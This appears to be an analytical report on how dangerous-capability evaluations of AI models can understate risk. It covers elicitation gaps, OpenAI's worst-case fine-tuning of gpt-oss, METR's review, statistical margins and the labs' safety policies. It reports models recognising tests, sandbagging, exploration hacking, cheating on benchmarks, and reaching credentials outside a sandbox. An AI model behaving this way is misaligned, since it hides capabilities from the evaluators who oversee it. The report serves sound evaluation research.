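A deployed model could sandbag on its own initiative only if it could tell that it was being tested, and there is strong evidence that models can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

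This measurement also has an elicitation problem. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the most revealing questions for each model. They also found that the company that made the model explained about 11% of the variance in ratings of real conversations.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether models raise the question themselves or act on the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence on that, which is mixed. In one experiment, inserting or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The second finding is more relevant to threshold verdicts, because dangerous-capability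 tests usually score answers and completed tasks rather than conduct such as covert action. However, the second experiment provides little evidence about the most capable closed models, or about models that recognise a test without writing it down.

Recognising a test can also raise a score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 got around a web-research benchmark by using the reasoning ability the benchmark was meant to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating could likewise have raised its scores in METR's tests.

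None of this work caught a deployed model deliberately failing a dangerous-capability test. That is only somewhat reassuring, because detection is unreliable. By Kaur's reasoning, if a method often misses real sandbaggers, a clean result barely changes the probability that a model is sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues' blue team missed Cedar after 160 hours of work. Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging by the models of 2025 would probably have been easier to detect, because nobody had specifically trained those models to hide it, but they offer no strong assurance.

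Sandbagging would also lower a model's score less if the model failed to recognise some tasks as tests. Suppose a model that can solve 60% of tasks recognises 80% of them as tests and performs on those like a model that can solve 20%. It would score 28%, which badly understates its ability but is still higher than the weaker model's score.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Anyone with enough skill can download gpt-oss and train its refusals away, so p* had to account for fine-tuning. Before the release, OpenAI tried to measure p* by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. It is the clearest published attempt to measure this part of the elicitation gap in advance.

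OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It applied its own best reinforcement learning methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left performance on general science questions unchanged. It then trained one copy further in biology and another in cybersecurity, giving both access to tools.

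The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold in both areas. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. OpenAI also compared the biology results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, because releasing gpt-oss would add less danger if equally capable models were already available.

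In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially on many tests. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and the browsing tool's help. The resulting model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that is rarely written down, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four external tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

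In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Scores on professional capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence intervals. OpenAI calls these 95% intervals, but it describes taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of its resampled scores, which would give 90% intervals. Without hints, every model scored zero on the simulated networks. Three other approaches, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss choose among several possible actions, added at most four points.

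The training had little to recover on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused them, so removing refusals could not help. After training, the model ignored the browser 74% of the time, and browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in earlier training. The study therefore found a large elicitation gap on a biology test that the released model refused to take, but a cybersecurity gap too small to distinguish from sampling error.

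OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues found that other open-weight models already scored at or near the released model's level on most biology tests. They had not fine-tuned the other models, so they probably underestimated their capabilities and overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

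They also list ways in which they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training sets were small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their scaffolds were basic. They did no further pre-training on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. The large budget they assumed therefore doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the model's capabilities, since an attacker with less money but better data or a better scaffold might get more out of it.

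### METR's review of the method

Outside reviewers advised OpenAI while it was still working on the tests. METR (2025) reports making 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, after seeing a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on the model o4-mini. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR counted eight, with one more partly addressed.

Several of OpenAI's changes improved elicitation. OpenAI added training data closer to the protocol-debugging test, reported refusals more fully, and checked whether more compute at test time would raise scores. It also reran every model on a corrected version of that test, because the earlier version had overestimated performance. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations on elicitation, including all four urgent ones, but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

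METR could not establish how close gpt-oss was to the High threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and METR describes it as close to the High threshold, so showing that a fine-tuned model is slightly weaker than o3 does not establish an obvious safety margin.

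The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights or what an attacker with more resources could do. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one reference to a draft, though it says its conclusions did not change.

### When fine-tuning sets an upper bound

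OpenAI's study and the password experiments used similar techniques for different purposes. OpenAI simulated a human attacker who would modify a model, while Greenblatt and Taylor tested what capabilities evaluators could elicit from a model that was not cooperating. Josh Clymer draws this distinction in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* and argues that the two purposes need different evidence.

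Whether a red team can stand in for human attackers depends mostly on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. If a red team of 100 full-time contractors fails to get a dangerous result, a smaller and less skilled group of criminals with the same access will probably fail too. The comparison holds only for a fixed period, so the developer has to repeat the test as outsiders' methods improve.

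Standing in for an uncooperative model is harder. Clymer's argument that fine-tuning removes sandbagging needs three premises:

1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
2. The training gives a worse score to a model that holds back.
3. When training punishes holding back, the model stops doing it.

The first premise can fail even if evaluators divide their tasks at random between training and testing, because dangerous-capability tests often have few tasks. Clymer imagines ten tasks, five for training and five for testing, and a model that sandbags only on one about colluding with other AI systems. A random split has a 50% chance of putting that task in the test set, so that the model is never trained on the task it sandbags. Oak did much the same with hacking. A model might also notice that it did not write the human demonstrations it is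 learning from, copy them during training, and go back to sandbagging when it generates its own text.

The second premise fails if the demonstrators or graders are not good enough. Llama-7B's demonstrations were not, and human experts' might not be either, even on tasks where the model is no better than people overall, because the best strategy for a model may differ from a person's. Clymer notes that AI agents working on machine-learning research problems check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do. Teaching a model to work like an expert could therefore make it worse. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategy, but evaluators still have to recognise good work.

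The experiments support the third premise best. Removing one simple habit should take few examples, and it did when the demonstrations were good. Reinforcement learning is less dependable because a model can only get rewards for strategies it tries. Researchers call deliberately avoiding the successful strategies exploration hacking. Clymer thinks human supervisors could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to attempt. He is more worried about sandbagging so rare that it hardly affects the training score, and about abilities that appear only over very long tasks and that developers can't easily train for.

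Clymer regards stress tests on artificial sandbaggers as the strongest evidence for his argument, particularly if the sandbaggers underperform in many different ways. So far, most of these tests have used one method, training a model to imitate a weaker one. He also suggested that evaluators can simply prompt a helpful-only model if models are incapable of targeted sandbagging, as he thought was the case for those available when he wrote. Li and colleagues' finding that newer models are better at recognising tests makes this shortcut harder to justify, although a sandbagger would need to do more than recognise a test.

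### Recovering a skill or teaching one

A model that passes a test after fine-tuning may have learned the skill from the fine-tuning. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, one demonstration raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The cause of Oak's improvement on hacking is less clear. The password raised its score by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35, so much of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from new learning or from repairing damage done by the red team's earlier training.

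Scores before training can't settle the question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden skill and a missing one can produce identical results at the start. They propose measuring how much information the model takes from the training data:

excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss when the model first sees the example − average loss of the final model on new examples)

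The loss, measured in bits, is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Suppose the final model's average loss is 0.5 bits. A model with a hidden skill might have a loss of 3.5 bits on the first example and 0.5 on every later one, for a total excess of 3 bits above the final average. A model that has to learn the skill might average 1.5 bits over 1,000 examples, for a total excess of 1,000 bits. The measure is still mainly a theoretical tool. Donoway and colleagues develop it with toy models and show that a single example can sometimes resolve a lot of uncertainty about a rule, so rapid improvement doesn't prove that the skill was already there.

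How much this matters depends on the verdict and the threat. The rule-out claim is stronger if a model fails even after evaluators have tried to teach it the skill. If the model passes, the evaluators need to ask whether the relevant actor could have given it the same training. Someone who has downloaded the weights could, so for an open-weight model like gpt-oss, a newly taught skill counts towards p* as much as a hidden one. It doesn't count if the actor can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers.

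## How large an elicitation gap would reverse a verdict

Published experiments have found elicitation gaps ranging from almost zero to more than 20 percentage points. Whether a gap changes a threshold verdict depends on how far the model's score is below the cutoff and how many tasks the evaluators ran.

### A worked example

Take a hypothetical test with a cutoff of 20%. A model solves 10 of 100 independent tasks, and the evaluators will make a rule-out claim only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is below the cutoff. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so the normal approximation gives

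upper bound = 10% + 1.645 × 3% = 14.9%

and the evaluators rule the capability out. The exact method gives 16.4% and the same verdict.

In its 2024 study of GPT-4, METR reported that better scaffolds added 8 percentage points and OpenAI's post-training added 26. If the relevant actor could improve on the evaluators' score by the same amounts, it would solve 18% or 36% of the tasks. The table shows what the evaluators would have concluded if they had obtained those scores.

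| Elicitation gap | Score without the gap | Upper bound with 100 tasks | Upper bound with 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14.9% (ruled out) | 10.5% (ruled out) |
| 8 points | 18% | 24.3% (not ruled out) | 18.6% (ruled out) |
| 26 points | 36% | 43.9% (crossed) | 36.8% (crossed) |

The 26-point gap reverses the verdict at any sample size. Evaluators who ran 10,000 tasks with the weaker elicitation would be 95% confident that the success rate was below 10.5%, even though the actor could reach 36%.

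The 8-point gap changes the verdict only in the smaller test. With an 18% success rate, the actor is still below the cutoff, but 100 tasks are too few to show it. About 1,000 would be enough. Whether a moderate gap changes the verdict therefore depends on the sample size. Once the gap exceeds the distance between the model's tested success rate and the cutoff (10 points here), the actor is over the cutoff, and a larger sample cannot change that.

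The 8 and 26 points are only illustrations. METR measured them on different tasks, and they could be applied here in more than one way. Its scaffolds raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38%, which is a gain of 8 points, a 27% increase in the success rate, or a 43% increase in the odds of success. Starting from 10%, these would give 18%, 12.7% and 13.7% respectively. With 100 tasks, the upper bound is above the cutoff in the first case and below it in the other two.

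### The break-even gap

Evaluators usually don't know the size of their elicitation gap, but they can work out how large it would have to be to undo a rule-out claim:

break-even gap = cutoff − upper bound on the success rate

In the example, this is 5.1 points. The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, keeping the score at 10% and the cutoff at 20%.

| Independent tasks | Standard error | Upper bound | Break-even gap |
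|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 25.6% | None (capability not ruled out) |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 14.9% | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 11.6% | 8.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 10.5% | 9.5 points |

Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 nearly doubles the break-even gap, but no sample size can raise it above 10 points. The formula slightly overstates the break-even gap because it adds the elicitation gap to the bound as a fixed amount, although the standard error grows as the success rate approaches 50%. If the evaluators reran the 100 tasks with better elicitation, a gain of a little over 4 points would undo the claim.

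A large elicitation gap may not reverse the verdict of a small test if the score is low enough. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs on AISI's simulated network, which rules out completion rates above 26%. If the cutoff were 50%, the break-even gap would be 24 points. But Mythos Preview's results showed that too small a token budget can cause a gap of that size on this network.

In the running example, the evaluators could report that the model solved 10 of 100 tasks with a named scaffold and token budget, and that they rule the capability out unless the relevant actor could get the model to solve about five more tasks per hundred. They should then explain why they think the actor could not, using evidence such as results from a second scaffold or a larger budget.

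Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation applies only to one testing configuration. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify the assumption that elicitation was adequate. A break-even gap makes that assumption specific enough to test. If the gap is ten points, an outside team with no more resources than the actor can refute the assumption by beating the evaluators' score by ten points.

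Evaluators can also allow for a gap when they decide how many attempts to make. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test, if an actor's success rate could be up to g higher than the evaluators', the evaluators have to show that their own rate is below p₀ − g instead of the limit p₀. With a limit of 5%, allowing for a gap of 3 points raises the number of consecutive failures needed from 59 to 149, and a gap of 4 points raises it to 299. If the gap could be 5 points or more, no number of failures is enough.

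### When the gap exceeds the standard error

The gap contributes more than sampling error to the mean squared error when

g > √(p(e) × (1 − p(e)) / n)

At a success rate of 10%, an elicitation gap is larger than the standard error if it exceeds 9.5 points with 10 tasks, 3 points with 100 or 0.9 points with 1,000. At 50%, where the standard error is largest, the figures are 15.8, 5 and 1.6 points. At either rate, an 8-point gap therefore exceeds the standard error in a test of 100 tasks but not in a test of 10.

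These figures assume independent tasks. In the earlier example of ten tasks run 100 times each, the elicitation gap would be a larger error than sampling noise only if it exceeded 9.2 points.

The larger of the two errors doesn't always change the verdict. With 100 tasks and a score of 10%, a 4-point elicitation gap is larger than the standard error but smaller than the break-even gap, so the rule-out claim still holds.

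### Chance reversals near the cutoff

Sampling error can put a score on the wrong side of the cutoff without any elicitation gap, but this is likely only when the true success rate is close to the cutoff. Suppose evaluators compare the score on 100 tasks with a cutoff of 20%. A model with a true rate of 10% has about a 0.2% chance of scoring 20% or more. At a true rate of 15% the chance is 11%, and at 18% it is 34%. With 1,000 tasks, the chance at 18% falls to about 6%.

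Manufacturers have the same problem when they approve production processes. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied an index of how comfortably a process stays within its tolerances. The index is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations, and manufacturers commonly require a value of at least 1.33. For each of 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, they resampled a set of 32 measurements 5,000 times to see how often the less common decision, whether approval or rejection, came up.

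The median was zero, so the decision practically never changed for at least half of the dimensions. The less common decision came up more than 20% of the time for 7.84% of dimensions, and more than 30% of the time for 4.77%. The unstable cases were concentrated near 1.33. Jiang and Yang emphasise how many dimensions were unstable, but their data also show that chance rarely matters far from a cutoff.

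They also prove that when the true value is exactly at the cutoff, the chance of approval approaches 50% however large the sample. More measurements only narrow the unstable zone, in proportion to 1/√n. A manufacturer can protect itself by adding a margin to the cutoff, and this margin shrinks at the same rate. With 32 measurements, raising the requirement from 1.33 to about 1.62 cuts the chance of approving a process exactly at the cutoff to roughly 5%.

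In an AI test, the upper bound already provides a margin of this kind. Evaluators have to add a separate margin for the elicitation gap:

highest score that allows a rule-out claim = cutoff − 1.645 × standard error − allowance for the gap

The manufacturing data can't show how many AI models fall near a cutoff. Scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests rose by 49 points in three months. When scores rise that fast, few models will land within a few points of any particular cutoff. Developers who release frequent small updates will have more borderline cases.

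### Noise in the gap itself

Evaluators can estimate a gap by running the test again with better elicitation, but the estimate has sampling error too. If the first set-up scores 10% on 100 tasks and the second scores 18% on 100 different ones, the estimated gap is 8 points, with a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval from about −2 to 18. Using the same tasks for both usually reduces the standard error. If the second set-up solved ten tasks that the first had missed, and missed two that the first had solved, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

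This matters most to evaluators who take their estimate of the gap from another study. METR's 8-point gain had a standard error of about 4.3 points if the two results it compared were independent. In the example with 10,000 tasks, including that uncertainty raises the upper bound from 18.6% to about 25%, so the evaluators can no longer rule the capability out. Almost all the remaining error comes from the borrowed estimate, so they cannot remove it by adding tasks to their own test.

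### Choosing the best of many scaffolds

Evaluators who want to close the gap will try many scaffolds, and the best score will tend to be too high. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, each with a true success rate of 18%, and the evaluators try each on 100 tasks. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 24%. That is above the 20% cutoff, even though the model's true success rate is below it with every scaffold.

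Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size, which for a fresh set of tasks is

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results across the candidates, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The best of several random draws from a bell curve is, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. In the example, h² is zero and σ is 3.8 points, so the overstatement is 5.9 points. It would be half as large if half the variance reflected real differences. It is also smaller when all the scaffolds attempt the same tasks, because they then share some of the error, and shared error doesn't affect which one scores highest.

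Improving a single scaffold step by step causes the same problem if the evaluators keep every change that appears to help. Suppose a change actually lowers the success rate by 3 points and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points. By the paper's calculation, evaluators who keep such a change overestimate its effect by 4.6 points on average.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found this bias across 11 open-weight models, where reporting the winning set-up's score gave results that were consistently too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect on leaderboards, where chance inflates the top scores among equally good models. This can distort a verdict that a new model is no more dangerous than the best existing one. If the existing model ranked first partly by luck, the new model will look weaker by comparison than it is.

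To avoid selection bias, evaluators can choose the scaffold on a development set of tasks and then run only that scaffold on separate test tasks. In the example, whichever scaffold they choose will average 18% on the test tasks, because its good luck in development doesn't carry over. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this separation is necessary even though trying out prompts doesn't train the model, because the bias comes from using the same data to select a prompt and to score it. In its elicitation protocol, AISI likewise tells its researchers to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks influences development.

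Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. If the evaluators use half of their 100 tasks for development, the standard error of a 10% score rises from 3 to 4.2 points, and the break-even gap falls from 5.1 to 3 points. Splitting is usually still worthwhile, because evaluators with a separate development set can try as many scaffolds as they like without inflating the final score. If they have only ten tasks, they will have to write new ones for development.

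A score inflated by selection bias can still be lower than p*. The bias then offsets part of the elicitation gap, but by an unknown amount.

### Can an unknown gap justify any margin?

One objection is that the break-even gap can't settle a verdict while the real gap is unknown, because someone who wants a stricter verdict can assume the real gap is larger and a developer can assume it is smaller. If evaluations can't set upper bounds on capabilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, even a model that solved no tasks might have a gap large enough to put it over the cutoff, and no safety margin would be enough.

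Some elicitation gaps are implausible given the actor's resources. In Redwood Research's example, a group of criminals is unlikely to elicit much more from a model than a larger red team did. But any actor can copy methods published by the machine-learning research community, which can do more work than any red team. Redwood Research therefore recommends forecasting and monitoring improvements in these methods, as well as testing again.

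Comparing a developer's elicitation with the effort threat actors would make also requires evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy at 50% on this point. The policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but did not relate them to threat actors' likely effort.

Performance curves can show how much an actor would gain from extra effort. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plotted success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, against a cap on the cost of each challenge, and found that success climbed steadily with spending. In defensive investigations, by contrast, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. If the curve has a steady slope, evaluators can convert the break-even gap into a budget:

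break-even budget = tested budget × 10^(break-even gap / gain per tenfold increase in budget)

If each tenfold increase in budget adds 4 points, the actor would need nearly 20 times the tested budget to reach the break-even gap of 5.1 points. If it adds 11.7 points, as AISI researchers found on FrontierMath, less than three times the budget would be enough. If it adds only one point, the actor would need more than 100,000 times the budget, which is beyond almost anyone. These figures assume that the gain per tenfold increase stays the same past the tested range. A better scaffold could also raise scores at every budget.

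Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a more theoretical reply. They treat testing as a way of estimating a lower bound, in which a model's estimated danger is the most severe capability that any test detects. If k is the sensitivity of the tests and is the same at every level of danger, then for all but the least dangerous models

average shortfall ≈ 1/k

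chance of missing a crossed threshold = e^(−k × d)

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold. On their illustrative scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, a sensitivity of 0.5 gives an average shortfall of about 2. Tests with that sensitivity would miss the crossing about 8% of the time for a model at level 10. If the sensitivity fell to 0.1 above level 6, for example because nobody had funded harder tests, they would miss it about 40% of the time.

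In this model, a large shortfall means that the tests are insensitive, which researchers could check on models with known hidden abilities. However, Bova and colleagues say that sensitivity is hard to infer from real evaluations. They also assume that tests never give false positives, and they leave to future work the upper-bound estimator that a rule-out claim needs. If all the tests use the same weak scaffold, they will tend to miss the same abilities, so adding more tests would raise sensitivity less than their number suggests.

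A forum exchange, *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, suggests replacing strict guarantees with probabilities. Evaluators would predict a distribution for how well the model could do with better elicitation, and compare its 95% upper bound with the agreed threshold. In the running example with 100 tasks, they might expect a gap of 4 points with a standard deviation of 3. Adding this to the 10% score gives an estimate of 14%, with a combined standard deviation of 4.2 points. The upper bound is then 21%, so they could not rule the capability out. If they treated the gap as exactly 4 points, the bound would be 19% and they would rule it out. Anyone who wanted a different margin would have to justify a different distribution with evidence from elicitation experiments on similar models and tasks.

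## How frontier developers treat the two errors

To justify a safety margin with evidence, a developer would have to publish its cutoff, its estimate of the elicitation gap and the experiments behind that estimate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish parts of this. Some of their early policies set numbers in advance, but the companies have since replaced most of those numbers with judgement.

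### Fixed margins and why they disappeared

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), early testing rules included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the capability threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold.

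A sixfold buffer has to cover growth between tests as well as any capability the evaluators failed to elicit. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, only a factor of 1.5 is left for the elicitation gap just before the next test. Even METR's modest scaffold gains on GPT-4, worth roughly a doubling of training compute, would exceed that margin, and Davidson and colleagues found that most post-training enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase.

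Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, had a similar weakness. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round. The safety margin in these evaluations was meant to cover the time between tests, so it included no separate allowance for weak elicitation during a test. The 2025 versions mention regular testing but give no fixed interval.

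In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. It instead required its evaluators to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic argued that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to say how large a buffer should be.

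It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of post-training enhancements to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The longer interval reduces the elicitation gap at the time of testing but gives outsiders more time to improve on the result before the next assessment.

In the same update, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its first policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late so that it could refine the elicitation. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic still believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had begun to track such omissions systematically.

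Anthropic's belief may have been correct, but Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest that step-by-step reasoning alone could have used up the whole buffer on some mathematics problems. Anthropic described the omissions in an internal report, so outsiders could not see which tests were affected or how close the scores on those tests were to a cutoff.

### What the policies ask for now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces this commitment in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* to the first version of the policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached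 the next level.

Anthropic's current policy separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument. If competitors can all show that their own models are safe, it promises to match their overall risk reduction. In other cases it may pause, but it hasn't committed to. A verdict that a model has crossed a threshold therefore has less automatic effect than under the old policy, and so does an error in that verdict.

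In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument concerns what to do after a verdict and gives no reason to hold the verdict itself to a lower standard.

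Anthropic's current text is less specific about elicitation than the 2024 one. It commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but sets no standard for prompts, tools, fine-tuning or token budgets, and does not ask for confidence intervals. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The policy is more exact about the relevant actor. For the lower biological and chemical threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-1 in its model reports, the actor is an individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For the higher threshold, CB-2, it is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists that such a team would otherwise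 need to recruit. An evaluator could use these descriptions to decide how much fine-tuning and computing power to apply, but Anthropic does not require this.

The company publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of all its deployed models, every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A better public scaffold for an old model does not trigger an early reassessment, whereas the 2024 policy counted six months of accumulated post-training enhancements as a reason to test again.

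OpenAI states its elicitation standard more directly. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework aims to approximate what the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could get from a model. Evaluators are supposed to test a version that almost never refuses the test questions, using the highest capability settings and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation round as a lower bound on what people could do with the model. It ties testing mainly to new releases and to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

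OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance against reasoning effort, meaning how much thinking a model does before it answers. Readers can see whether a score was still rising at the highest setting, which reveals part of the elicitation gap. The curve cannot show what a different scaffold or further training would have added.

OpenAI also uses the card to forecast how often the model will produce disallowed content, such as harassment, in ordinary use. It replays past conversations with the new model and applies Fisher's exact test to the changes, at a significance level of 0.1 with no correction for multiple comparisons. Two changes were significant, including a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI can compare forecasts made this way with real use, and in one such comparison they were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Nobody can check a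 bioweapons test this way, because the harm it stands in for is rare and too serious to wait for.

Google DeepMind uses numerical "alert thresholds" set below its critical levels. In 2025 it aimed to give models suitable scaffolds and other aids, so that its tests would cover the systems people were likely to build with those models. Its Gemini 3 Pro report gave counts of challenges solved, which readers can use to calculate an interval for sampling error.

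| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | In words, except for a doubling of the rate of AI progress | In words | In words |
| Numerical cutoff | None in the policy | "Canary thresholds" on cyber tests | "Alert thresholds" on early-warning tests |
| Elicitation standard | "Significant effort"; no methods specified | Highest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds | Suitable scaffolds and other aids |
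| Margin for error | No figure since 2024; stricter blocking of risky requests | Stronger safeguards when it cannot rule a capability out | Alert set below the critical level |
| Repeat testing | Report every three to six months, sooner for much more capable models | New releases and unexpectedly large gains | Regularly, with no fixed interval |

In some of the companies' tests, sampling error hardly matters now. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and tested whether it could find 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that it found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. If the vulnerabilities are independent, the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the difference is about seven times its standard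 error. The remaining doubts are about how well the test stands in for the dangerous capability and how fully the model's abilities were elicited. For instance, the model may have seen some of the published flaws in training, and finding a flaw is only part of an attack.

The same model more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than any other recent Claude model outside the Mythos 5.2 release. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. This uncertainty affects a test of over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), where Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Mythos 5 did so in 39%. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, but the newer model may have become better behaved, or it may have been more careful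 because it suspected a test.

### Verdicts of "cannot rule out"

When a developer cannot measure an error, it can apply the stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. These protections include classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model, but Opus 4's knowledge of such weapons had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer do so, and a firm answer would take longer study. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time without those protections because it judged it to be below the threshold.

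OpenAI's "High" cyber verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was also precautionary, but here OpenAI doubted whether its evaluations were a good proxy for the threshold capability. The model had passed all three cutoffs, so weak elicitation could not have caused the uncertainty.

The same month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The judgement now depended on assessments more subjective than the company wanted. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such a report only after a model crossed the threshold.

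OpenAI used the same wording one level up in August 2026, when it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. It paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, less than four weeks later, it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level, so the cautious verdict was not a false alarm in this case. "Cannot rule out" can mean either that a score might be too low or that a test might be measuring the wrong thing, and these problems call for different further work.

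Sampling error had no apparent role in the reasons given for Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex or Opus 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how to interpret its evidence, and OpenAI's doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex was about how a test differs from a real attack. More attempts at the same tasks would not have resolved these doubts.

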